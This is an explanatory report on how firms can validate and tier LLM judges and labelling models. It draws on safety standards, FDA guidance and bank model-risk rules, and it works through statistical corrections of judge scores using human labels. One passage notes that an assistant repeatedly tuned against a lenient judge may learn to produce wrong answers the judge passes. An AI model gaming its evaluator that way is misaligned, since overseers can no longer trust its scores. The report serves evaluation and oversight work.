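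Under part 8 of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles (second edition, 2018), whether a tool needs qualification depends partly on the other checks that could catch its errors. Engineers first ask whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into a safety-related part or fail to detect one. If it could, they estimate how likely they are to prevent or catch the malfunction. High confidence that they would puts the tool in the lowest of three classes, which requires no qualification, and low confidence puts it in the highest. For tools in the upper two classes, engineers choose among methods such as validating the tool or evaluating how its maker developed it. The recommended methods depend on how dangerous a failure of the vehicle part would be.

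Unlike DO-330, the automotive standard treats inserting an error and missing one as the same kind of impact. It then separates tools by whether somebody would notice the error. Engineers at the retailer read the answers that the judge fails but not the ones it passes, so a cautious assessor would classify the judge by its passes, where errors are less likely to be noticed.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a test that suits LLM judges even better in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI models that produce evidence for decisions about drugs. A model's risk depends on its influence, which is how much its output counts relative to other evidence, and on the consequence of a wrong decision. In one FDA example, a drug can have a life-threatening side effect, and a model alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose and which need monitoring in hospital.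 Both influence and consequence are high. In another, a model checks whether vials contain the right volume of a drug, but the manufacturer also tests a sample of the vials before releasing a batch, so the model has less influence.

By the influence test, the retailer's judge would need less validation if the firm ran a customer trial before each release. The firm can therefore either validate the judge more thoroughly or rely on it less.

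### Four helpers and what each would need

The tests from these fields can be combined to sort four auxiliary models:

| Auxiliary model | Harm if it is wrong | Other evidence | Would anyone notice? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge for daily prompt changes | An engineer keeps a worse prompt | A separate test before release | Usually, at the release test | Low |
| Judge behind a published score | Buyers and researchers rely on a wrong figure | Other benchmarks | Only if outsiders can inspect the answers | Medium |
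| Judge that gates a medical assistant | Patients receive dangerous advice | None, unless clinicians also review answers | Perhaps only after a patient is harmed | High |
| Labelling model for training data | The next assistant learns from bad examples | Tests of the trained assistant | Perhaps, but the cause is hard to trace | Medium or high |

**Daily prompt changes.** An engineer at the retailer rewrites the assistant's instructions a few times a day and runs a judge on 100 questions to see whether each change helped. This judge needs a named owner, an entry in the inventory and a quick test. For the test, the engineer could plant one error in each of 30 correct answers. If the judge caught all 30, the engineer could be 95% confident that it missed fewer than 10% of such errors. The retailer's existing judge, which has a specificity of about 25%, would catch seven or eight and fail. This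 test takes so little work that even the lowest tier should include it.

The low tier is justified only because a separate test comes later. If the same judge also grades the release test, it will probably repeat its mistakes there. Worse, after a few hundred small changes, each kept because this judge scored it well, the assistant may have become good at producing wrong answers that the judge passes.

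Suppose a developer uses an LLM judge to score its model and a rival's, then publishes both scores. Both models answer 80% of the questions correctly, and the judge passes 95% of the correct answers from each. But it passes 30% of the developer's wrong answers and only 10% of the rival's, perhaps because the developer's model writes more confidently. The developer's model scores 82% and the rival's 78%, a four-point gap caused entirely by the judge's errors.

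The developer should therefore have people mark a random sample of answers from each model and calculate the judge's error rates for each model separately. It should publish the score with those rates and the judge's version and instructions, and release the answers where it can so that outsiders can look for mistakes. Someone with no stake in the ranking should review the work.

A company might use an LLM judge to check an assistant that answers patients' questions about their medicines. If the company releases any version in which the judge finds no dangerous answers, it needs to know how many dangerous answers the judge misses.

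Clinicians could write a set of answers that give wrong doses, overlook drug interactions or miss symptoms that should have sent the patient to hospital. To show with 95% confidence that the judge misses fewer than 1% of such answers, the company would need a set of 299, and the judge would have to catch them all. If it missed one, the company would need a set of 473 with no further misses. A judge that catches every wrong dose might still overlook most interactions, so the company would need enough answers with each kind of error. The test would also cover only errors that the clinicians thought to include.

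The company needs an independent reviewer who can stop it from using this judge. Clinicians should read a random sample of the answers the judge passed before every release, and the company should validate the judge again after any change to it or its instructions. The company also needs a plan for reviewing answers if the judge fails. All this is expensive, but following the FDA's approach, the company could reduce the burden by having clinicians read enough of the answers themselves that the judge becomes one piece of evidence among several.

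Suppose 15,000 of the retailer's 50,000 transcripts are really unresolved, and the labelling model tags 10% of those "resolved". That puts 1,500 unresolved conversations into the training set. If the model also keeps 95% of the resolved ones, the unresolved conversations make up about 4% of the training set. Staff who read 300 transcripts from that set at random would find about 13 unresolved ones.

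DO-330's reasoning puts the labelling model in a high tier because its errors become part of the product. The automotive reasoning allows a lower tier if tests of the trained assistant would reveal the damage. But those tests might show that the new assistant is worse without showing why, and they might miss the damage if the same language model tagged the transcripts and graded the tests. A medium tier seems right for the retailer, provided staff check a random sample of kept transcripts and the firm stores every tag so it can rebuild the data. If the labelling model instead removed dangerous advice from the medical assistant's training data, it would belong in the high tier.

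### Who decides the tier

One objection to tiering is that the people who assign the tiers have a reason to assign low ones. The team that built a judge usually knows best how the firm uses it, but a high tier means more work for that team and a later release. How much depends on the judge is also open to interpretation, which makes an optimistic answer easy to give. SR 26-2 recognises the problem and advises banks to address conflicts of interest between the people who develop models and the people who validate them.

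The retailer has no bank examiner to press it to correct a low tier, and in banking that outside pressure may also be weakening. In a statement reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, says he wants examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about "policies, process, documentation". A judge in the wrong tier looks like a documentation problem until it lets something harmful through. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap recent limits on supervisory criticism because they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

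Supporters of tiering can reply that equal treatment doesn't remove the incentive to avoid validation. If every model needs full validation, a team that wants to avoid the work will argue that its software isn't a model, as most banks did with Copilot. The software then stays off the inventory and nobody looks for it, whereas a low-tier model has an entry that a reviewer can question.

A firm can also base tiers on facts instead of opinions. It could ask whether a release can go ahead on this judge's score alone, whether the score will appear outside the company, and whether the model's output enters training data. A "yes" to any of these would rule out the lowest tier. The team could still answer falsely, but that is riskier for them than giving an optimistic estimate of materiality, because someone else can check the answer.

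Someone outside the team should check the tiering. The UK regulator expects an informed and objective party to review a bank's tiering periodically. At the retailer, an auditor could pick ten low-tier models at random and trace where their outputs went. If a fifth of the low-tier models belonged in a higher tier, the auditor would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one. The audit would also catch models whose use had changed, such as a judge first used to test prompts and later to approve releases.

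These measures answer most of the objection, but they assess models one at a time. Suppose 20 teams each run a judge on the same vendor's language model, and each has honestly assigned its judge a low tier. If an update makes that language model more lenient, all 20 judges may start passing bad answers on the same day. SR 26-2 asks banks to assess this kind of aggregate risk, which arises when several models share assumptions, data or methods. No single team can see this risk from its own judge, so whoever keeps the inventory has to record which language model each judge runs on and set a tier for each group of judges that share one.

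## The case for correcting the scores by sampling human labels

The first two positions focus on checking the judge, and differ over how much checking each judge needs. A third position focuses on the accuracy of the figure the firm reports. The judge marks everything, people mark a random sample, and the firm uses the sample to estimate the error in the judge's total. If the retailer can show that "94% correct" is accurate to within three percentage points, the quality of the judge matters much less.

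*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known version, adapted from survey sampling. Its method gives valid confidence intervals "without making any assumptions" about the model that supplies the predictions. The guarantee comes from drawing the human-labelled sample at random, so a 95% interval will contain the true value about 95% of the time even if the judge is opaque or badly designed. A bank's validator would want to know why the firm chose this judge and marking scheme, but the interval's validity doesn't depend on those reasons.

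Researchers more often check that a judge agrees well with people and then run their statistics on its raw scores. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against ever doing this. In one demonstration, the analysis produced a highly significant but false finding, even though a real judge had reached "substantial agreement" with human raters and the study used several judges, a held-out validation set and two human raters. In Arawjo's simulations, the risk of a false finding from numeric scores often peaked when agreement was "almost perfect", probably because such a judge makes too little random error to hide a small systematic error, which then looks like a real effect.

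### How a judge's errors distort the score

Let $\theta$ be the share of answers that are truly correct, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. The judge's expected pass rate $p$ rises in a straight line from $1-q_0$, for a model that gets everything wrong, to $q_1$, for a model that gets everything right:

$$p = (1-q_0) + J\,\theta, \qquad \text{where } J = q_1 + q_0 - 1$$

The slope is Youden's J again.

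A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If a model is right 60% of the time, its expected score is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 66%. If it is right 90% of the time, its expected score is 84%. The judge overstates accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is above 75%, so the expected score is correct only at exactly 75%. For the retailer's judge, that point is about 93%, close to the assistant's true accuracy of 94%.

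Judging more answers narrows the confidence interval around the raw score but doesn't correct the score's bias. With 1,000 answers, the usual 95% interval is 66% ± 2.9 points, which excludes the true 60%. With 10,000 answers, it would be 66% ± 0.9 points. Lee and colleagues simulated this judge 10,000 times at each of 21 levels of true accuracy. At all but a few levels, the raw score's interval almost never contained the true value.

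### Two corrections

Suppose the firm also draws a random sample of 200 answers, separate from the 1,000 judged ones, and has both people and the judge mark them. People consider 120 correct and 80 incorrect. The judge passes 108 of the correct answers and 24 of the incorrect ones, so its measured sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 70%.

The older correction solves the equation above for $\theta$. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges:

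$$\hat\theta_{RG} = \frac{\hat p-(1-\hat q_0)}{\hat J}$$

Here that is (0.66 − 0.30) / 0.60, which recovers the true 60%. But the firm has only estimated the error rates, and the uncertainty in those estimates carries over into the result. With $n$ judged answers, and with $m_1$ correct and $m_0$ incorrect answers in the human-labelled sample, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{J^2}$$

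The three terms in the numerator are 0.000224, 0.000420 and 0.000270. Dividing their sum by 0.36 gives a variance of 0.00254, which is a standard error of about five points, so the corrected score is 60% ± 9.9 points.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't estimate the two error rates separately. It takes the judge's average on all the judged answers and adds the average difference between the human and judge verdicts on the labelled sample:

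$$\hat\theta_{PPI} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{judge}_i \;+\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\text{human}_j-\text{judge}_j)$$

In the sample of 200, people passed 60% and the judge passed 66%, so the firm subtracts six points from the judge's 66% and again gets 60%. The variance of this estimate is the judge's pass-rate variance divided by 1,000 (0.000224) plus the variance of the human-minus-judge differences divided by 200 (0.000882), which gives an interval of ± 6.5 points.

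Both corrections remove the bias. However, if the firm had ignored the judge's verdicts and reported only that people passed 120 of 200 answers, its interval would have been 60% ± 6.8. Compared with that, adding the 1,000 judged answers narrowed the margin of error by 0.3 points with PPI and widened it considerably with Rogan–Gladen.

### What a judge is worth in human labels

Both corrections start with the human pass rate on the labelled sample and add a multiple, $\lambda$, of the difference between the judge's pass rates on the large set and on the sample. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. The appendix to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that setting it to 1/J gives Rogan–Gladen. For this judge, 1/J is 1.67, so Rogan–Gladen magnifies the random difference between the two pass rates by two-thirds.

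Ordinary PPI can do worse than human labels alone when the predictions are poor, so *PPI++* (2023) chooses the value of $\lambda$ that makes the interval narrowest. The best value for this judge is 0.53, which shrinks the interval to ± 5.6. The table compares the methods for this judge and for a much better one with 95% sensitivity and specificity. The "worth" columns give the number of human labels that would produce the same interval without a judge.

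| Method, with 200 human labels | Weaker judge | Worth | Stronger judge | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ± 6.8 | 200 | ± 6.8 | 200 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ± 9.9 | 90 | ± 4.8 | 410 |
| Ordinary PPI | ± 6.5 | 220 | ± 4.3 | 490 |
| Tuned PPI (PPI++) | ± 5.6 | 290 | ± 3.9 | 610 |

The three corrections rank in the same order for both judges. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, if the samples are large and the labelled answers resemble the rest, ordinary PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also proved that tuned PPI is as precise as any standard method can be for pass-or-fail verdicts. In their simulations with a judge that was right only 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from tuned PPI.

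So a firm can get a valid estimate from a weak judge, but this saves little labour. On the retailer's 200 marked answers, Rogan–Gladen gives 94% ± 20 points and ordinary PPI gives roughly 94% ± 4.7. The staff's marks alone give 94% ± 3.3, which is enough to show that the assistant clears the 90% line, so the retailer could have justified this release without running the judge.

The retailer's judge does so badly partly because the assistant is good. Even when judging is free, ordinary PPI beats human labels alone only if the judge disagrees with people on less than about $\theta(1-\theta)$ of answers, where $\theta$ is the model's accuracy. That limit is 24% for a model that is right 60% of the time, but less than 6% for one that is right 94% of the time. The retailer's judge disagrees with the staff on 10%. As a model improves, its judge must also improve to remain useful for this purpose.

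### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) formalised this observation as a theorem in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. Suppose that verdicts are pass or fail, people label a random sample, and the judge agrees with people no more often than the model being evaluated answers correctly. Then no unbiased correction can give a more precise estimate than twice as many human labels would give alone, however many answers the judge marks.

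The proof has two steps. Dorner and colleagues first show that the most a judge can contribute depends on the correlation $\rho$ between its verdicts and the human ones. The human labels are worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times their number, and tuned PPI reaches this maximum as the judged set grows. They then show that when the judge is no better than the model, $\rho^2$ can't exceed 0.5, which makes the maximum 2.

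To see where the second step comes from, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and its judge agrees with people on 900 of the answers. The judge then makes 100 mistakes, and the model has given only 100 wrong answers. If every mistake is a wrong answer passed, the judge passes everything and its verdicts carry no information. At best, it catches all 100 wrong answers and also fails 100 correct ones. Even then, half its fail verdicts are false alarms, $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and 200 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts give at most the precision of 360 labels without the judge.

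The theorem applies to the retailer because its judge agrees with the staff 90% of the time, while the assistant is right 94% of the time. The judge's benefit is far below the theorem's limit, since with a $\rho^2$ of 0.03, adding its scores to 200 human labels gives at most the precision of 207 human labels alone.

If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit on how much it can multiply the value of the human labels rises from two to four. A real judge may fall far short of that limit. The weaker judge in the table makes fewer than half as many mistakes as its model (18% against 40%), but it can multiply the labels' value by at most 1.6. The maximum for the stronger judge is about five.

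Dorner and colleagues point out some ways around the limit. Marking may be much easier than answering, for example when the judge has an answer key, so a judge can be more reliable than a model that is more capable overall. A developer can also ask for the judge's probability that an answer is correct instead of a pass or fail. Using probabilities always helped when Llama 3.1 405B judged models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The gain slightly exceeded a factor of two for a model about five points less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for a stronger model. The limit matters most for the newest models, since the developer of the best model available has no better model to judge it with.

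### How much labour judges have saved in practice

The theorem is from 2024 and judges have improved since, but they still save few human labels in recent tests. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had each of eight models judged by the other seven on questions with known answers. A Rogan–Gladen correction would need fewer human labels than marking a random sample directly for only 6 of the 56 judge–model pairs on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and for none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images.

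The correction saved the most labels when GPT-5.5 judged Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model. In that case, having people mark the answers directly took 1.45 times as many labels as the correction. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, its verdicts were right 84% of the time, but the correction needed four times as many labels as direct marking. These figures assume unlimited free judging and an ideal mix of correct and incorrect answers in the labelled sample.

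Lee and colleagues found something similar on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' replies. None of their seven judges made the Rogan–Gladen estimate more precise than human votes alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini did so on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so the task matters as well as the judge. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must exceed about 85% on both before Rogan–Gladen can help at all. If the model being evaluated is right 94% of the time, the judge must exceed 95% on both.

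Both studies somewhat understate the benefit of using judges because they use the noisier correction. Tuned PPI should turn most of those losses into small gains. But Chen and colleagues tried it on Chatbot Arena data, with 10% of the votes as the labelled sample, and got 90% intervals 27 to 30 points wide. The 41 to 49 human votes in each sample would alone give intervals of about 24 to 26 points under the usual formula. Using judges seems to have saved no human labelling there either, although the tuned intervals were about a third as wide as the Rogan–Gladen ones.

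*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares judges' scores with workers' own ratings. Calibrating the scores against workers' labels almost eliminated the average bias, but for estimating the share of outputs that workers found acceptable, a constant that ignored the judge did about as well. The judges' scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in the ratings, so they could narrow the estimate's margin of error by about 4% at best. Removing the bias therefore doesn't show that a judge is informative, since the human labels alone may be enough to remove it.

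Arawjo offers a rule of thumb that would have predicted most of these results. A judge is worth using in a correction if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, and is too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The stronger judge in the table scores 0.80, the weaker one just misses the 0.4 threshold at 0.385, and the retailer's fails badly. The firm can calculate $\rho^2$ from the same 200 labels it uses for the correction, so it ends up testing its judge even if it only cares about its reported number.

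Running the judge also costs money. Under the formula that Choi and colleagues derive, the stronger judge saves money with Rogan–Gladen only if each verdict costs less than about a fifth as much as a human label, and the weaker judge wouldn't save money even if it were free. If each of the stronger judge's verdicts cost a thousandth as much as a human label, it would reduce the total cost by roughly 70%, not counting the cost of finding enough wrong answers to label.

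A firm may get a similar benefit by choosing more carefully which answers people mark. Choi and colleagues also grouped GPT-5.5's answers by how confident the model said it was, and sampled from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.46 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample, which would need roughly a quarter more labels to match it. The method works even if the model is overconfident. However, taking equal numbers from every group raised the error to 4.56 points, because too many of the labels went to small groups.

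### When the labelled sample is old

Everything so far assumes that people label a fresh random sample of the answers the firm is testing. Firms would rather label one set and reuse it. Rogan–Gladen has an advantage here because it uses the labels only to estimate how often the judge accepts correct and incorrect answers, so the labelled set can contain a different mix of the two from the answers being tested.

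Lee and colleagues tested this with the 70%/90% judge. They fixed the model's true accuracy at 50% and varied the accuracy in the labelled set from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased throughout, while PPI was biased towards the accuracy of the labelled set. If the labelled set is 75% correct, the PPI formula gives an average estimate of 0.75 + 0.6 × (0.50 − 0.75), or 60%, when the true accuracy is 50%.

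The retailer would get worse estimates if it reused its 200 answers for a later version whose true score had fallen from 94% to 84%. Ordinary PPI would give about 92%. Rogan–Gladen would be right on average, but its interval would extend more than 20 points on either side.

Rogan–Gladen's advantage depends on the judge's sensitivity and specificity staying the same. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail if the judge responds to an answer's length or style, and suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers. The rates may also differ between models, and correcting one model's scores with rates estimated on another can then reverse a comparison. A fresh random sample for each model avoids the problem, but the firm then has to pay for new labels at every release.

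The number of labels needed depends heavily on the case. Lee and colleagues ran their simulations with 1,000 judged answers and either 200 or 500 labelled ones, and the corrected intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. In one of their examples, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than ten points wide. The interval is that narrow partly because the judge's raw score is 30%, which implies a true accuracy of zero for the 70%/90% judge, and the interval can't extend below zero. For a model that is right 60% of the time, their formula requires about 560 labels for the same width, even with unlimited judging, while estimating accuracy from human labels alone would take about 370.

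They also propose marking a small pilot set first and then choosing how many correct and incorrect answers to label. For the 70%/90% judge and the 60% model, this would narrow the interval only from ±9.9 to ±9.7. The method also requires a ready supply of wrong answers, which would probably have to be planted.

Correcting a judge's scores with too few labels can be worse than not correcting them. Lee and colleagues used three judges to rank six models by their Chatbot Arena win rates, and checked how often each ranking exactly matched the human one. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the correction raised the rate of exact matches from 0% to 37%. With GPT-4.1, it lowered the rate from 86% to 46%. When they increased the labelled share from 10% to 40%, the correction helped GPT-4.1 too, raising its rate from 61% to 75%. A firm that only wants to know which model is better may therefore be better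 off not correcting a good judge's scores unless it can afford many labels.

### What a correction leaves unrepaired

Correcting the average score doesn't change the individual verdicts. The retailer would still be sending its engineers a list of answers that the judge had failed, most of which are correct. Likewise, staff could mark a sample of transcripts to estimate how many unresolved conversations the labelling model had let into the training set, but they wouldn't know which ones to remove. A firm that acts on individual verdicts needs a judge that is good enough to trust with each one.

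The guarantee also covers only the number that the firm chose to estimate. Suppose 20 of the 200 labelled answers are about refunds. The corrected score for all answers may be accurate to within a few points, but the score for refunds could be off by more than ten points because it is based on only 20 labels. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, calibration made the scores accurate on average, but the share of outputs they placed above the acceptance threshold was still typically off by 10.7 percentage points. Correcting that share directly reduced the error to 0.1 points or less.

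Finally, both methods assume the human labels are correct. They adjust the judge's average to match what the human average would be, so if the retailer's staff wrongly pass answers that misstate the returns policy, the corrected score will count those answers as correct, and the confidence interval will not reflect the error.

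## The case that matching human raters is enough

Correcting a judge's score treats human marks as the standard. From this, many practitioners conclude that a judge already meets the standard if it marks as well as a competent person.

Before it had a judge, the retailer would have asked its support staff to mark the test answers. It might have trained them for an afternoon and checked how often they agreed. It would probably never have measured each person's sensitivity and specificity, or asked an outside reviewer to approve them. If the retailer would have released an assistant based on those marks, it seems inconsistent to reject marking of the same quality because a model produced it. Human agreement also limits what anyone can reasonably demand of a judge. If two experts agree with each other on only 81% of answers, neither would meet a requirement that the judge agree with an expert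 on 95%.

A model judge costs far less than a human rater. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five models compare pairs of chatbot answers and paid about $157 for some 60,000 responses. That is roughly half a cent per comparison when a judge sees each pair in both orders. A person who earns $20 an hour and spends two minutes on each comparison costs 67 cents per comparison, or about 130 times as much. For 4,000 comparisons, the judge would cost about $21, while the person would cost about $2,700 and need more than three weeks of full-time work. Judges are also faster, which matters even where people vote for free. Arena (2026), whose leaderboards rank models by users' votes, now publishes calibrated automatic scores for new models while it waits for votes to accumulate.

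### The study behind the practice

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) provided the evidence that made this argument popular. The researchers wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two models had answered better. GPT-4 compared the same pairs of answers in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its choice changed with the order.

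On the first questions, leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Counting ties, the figures were 66% and 63%. On the follow-up questions, counting ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 66% of the time and two people agreed 67% of the time. With this many votes, GPT-4's four-point lead without ties could be chance, so the results are stronger evidence that it matches a human rater than that it outperforms one.

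A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other if it gives the consensus answer more reliably than they do. Suppose each person gives the consensus answer about 89% of the time and their slips are independent. Two people will then agree about 81% of the time, while a judge that always gave the consensus answer would agree with each of them 89% of the time. Some of GPT-4's disagreements with people may have been human slips. When the researchers showed people GPT-4's reasons for disagreeing with them, the people found those reasons reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. However, a fluent explanation can also lead someone to abandon a correct answer.

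The six models ranged from GPT-4 down to the much weaker LLaMA-13B, so many comparisons were easy. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the models were closely matched and nearly 100% of the time when they were most unequal. It was also much worse at checking facts than at predicting preferences. In a small test on maths questions, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. This fell to 3 of 20 when the researchers had it solve each problem first and then gave it its own solution.

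### The alternative annotator test

Two similar averages don't tell a firm whether it can replace its raters. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the question into a statistical test with a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three people to mark the same 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each item, compare how well the judge and the left-out rater agree with the remaining raters. A tie counts in favour of both.
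3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the rater, $\rho^f$, and the share on which the rater did at least as well as the judge, $\rho^h$.
4. Subtract an allowance, $\varepsilon$, from the rater's share, because the judge is cheaper. The judge wins if $\rho^f$ is significantly greater than $\rho^h - \varepsilon$.
5. Repeat for every rater, with a statistical correction for making several comparisons. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

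Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe, three of the retailer's support staff, each mark the same 100 answers as pass or fail. The judge disagrees with all three on ten answers. On another 15, it agrees with two of them and disagrees with the third, who is Ana nine times, Ben five times and Chloe once.

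| Rater left out | Judge closer | Rater closer | Tie | Judge's share | Rater's share | Judge wins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 10 | 81 | 90% | 91% | Yes |
| Ben | 5 | 10 | 85 | 90% | 95% | Yes |
| Chloe | 1 | 10 | 89 | 90% | 99% | No |

The judge trails Ana by one point, Ben by five and Chloe by nine. All three gaps are smaller than the 15-point allowance, but with only 100 answers the gap with Chloe isn't significantly smaller. The judge therefore beats Ana and Ben but not Chloe, which is enough to pass. With a 10-point allowance ($\varepsilon = 0.1$), it would have beaten nobody. The allowance is largest for experts because their time costs the most, although mistakes in expert work may have the most serious consequences. Calderon and colleagues let researchers justify a different value, and they list the consequences of mistakes as one possible reason.

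The basic test has a serious weakness when nearly all the answers are good. If three staff members had marked the 200 answers from the retailer's original check and never disagreed, the judge would differ from them on 20. That is a gap of ten percentage points, which on 200 answers is significantly less than 15. The judge would therefore beat all three raters on the test despite missing three-quarters of the wrong answers.

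Something similar happened with real data. Experts rating a set of article summaries gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B, a small model, passed the test on consistency, apparently because it also gave top scores most of the time. Its scores across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. Calderon and colleagues recommend giving rare labels more weight in such cases, and the retailer would need to do so.

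A firm could also make a poor judge pass by choosing poor raters, so proponents of this standard tell researchers to report how well the raters agree with each other.

### How often models pass

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. Without worked examples or other help in the prompt, none passed on the MT-Bench data from Zheng and colleagues' study. A judge can therefore match people's average agreement and still fail to show that it can replace them. However, the raters had marked only about 82 items each, which makes it harder to pass.

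Newer models do better, but not on every task. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor test that works even when different people label different items. The test repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and measures agreement before and after. The model passes if the researchers can be confident that the swap raises disagreement by less than 10%.

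Across 18 models and 20 datasets, 35% of the model–dataset pairs passed, or 47% when each model used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. But no model passed with the standard prompt on a dataset about loneliness, where people agreed closely (0.90 on a chance-corrected scale). Replacing one of the three human labels with the best model's label reduced agreement to 0.61.

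One dataset, of small photographs, had independent correct labels, so the researchers could check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Passing the test means little if the human raters barely agree with each other. In simulations, random labels started to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2. About 100 items were often enough. For the retailer, having three people mark 100 answers would take ten hours and cost $200 at the earlier rates, which is a small cost if it then uses the judge for many releases. But because results vary so much by task, the firm can't rely on somebody else's study instead.

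### A judge that is wrong about answers but right about systems

Developers often care only about which system is better. Collot and colleagues' derivation implies that a judge with the same error rates for two systems shrinks the measured difference between them but doesn't reverse it. A judge that is often wrong about individual answers could therefore still rank systems correctly, given enough answers.

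The best support comes from research on search engines. TREC, an evaluation programme run by the US standards institute NIST, has long paid people to decide which documents are relevant to a query. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues ranked 77 sets of search results from 19 teams, once with human labels and once with a model's (*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*). The two rankings were highly correlated, even though people judged relevance more strictly than the model. When people labelled with the model's help, the ranking was no closer to the fully human one, so the extra labour had no obvious benefit.

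Researchers usually compare rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026), tau was 0.90 to 0.93, above a common threshold of 0.9 for treating two rankings as equivalent, while a weighted kappa for individual labels was as low as 0.52. But *NormasTCU* (2026) reports a tau of only 0.79 to 0.87 on one measure of search quality. With 15 systems, about seven to eleven of the 105 pairs were in the wrong order, including some among the top four systems. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) also found that the top ranks were less stable than the overall order. This is a problem for developers, who usually choose between good systems that are close together.

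A good ranking is also weak evidence of good labels. In *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025), a baseline that treated documents as irrelevant agreed with people less often than expected by chance. The system scores based on its labels still had a correlation of 0.70 with those based on human labels.

In the most direct recent test for chatbots, Han and Kim had five LLM judges compare answers from nine systems in 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests that users had already voted on. The judges agreed poorly with individual votes, with a median kappa of 0.22. But two cheap models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ordered all but about two of the 36 pairs of systems as the voters did. With only 25 verdicts per pair, each of these two judges identified the voters' favourite in 22 of the 23 pairs where the voters had a clear preference. The voters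 needed 50 or more votes per pair to settle eight of those 23.

The other three judges did worse. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each reversed about six of the 36 pairs, and GPT-6 Luna reversed about 15, though Han and Kim ran Luna with its reasoning turned off. Collecting more verdicts didn't correct these judges' rankings, because their errors favoured particular companies. Luna scored Anthropic's systems about 25 points higher than voters did and Google's 11 points lower. This violates the assumption of equal error rates on which the ranking argument depends. The votes measure what users liked, so a judge that disagreed with them may sometimes have been right about which answer was more accurate. Still, a developer who wanted to predict users' preferences would have needed some human votes to know which judge to trust.

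### When one judge marks everything

The most serious objection to the parity argument is that different people make different mistakes, while a single judge can repeat the same mistake across the whole test. Suppose ten raters mark 100 answers each, and each is typically about five points too strict or too lenient. If their biases are independent and centred on zero, the combined score will typically be off by about 1.6 points. If one judge that is five points too lenient marks all 1,000 answers, the score will be five points too high, even though the judge is as good as any one of the raters. The alternative annotator test would not detect this difference because it compares the judge with one person at a time.

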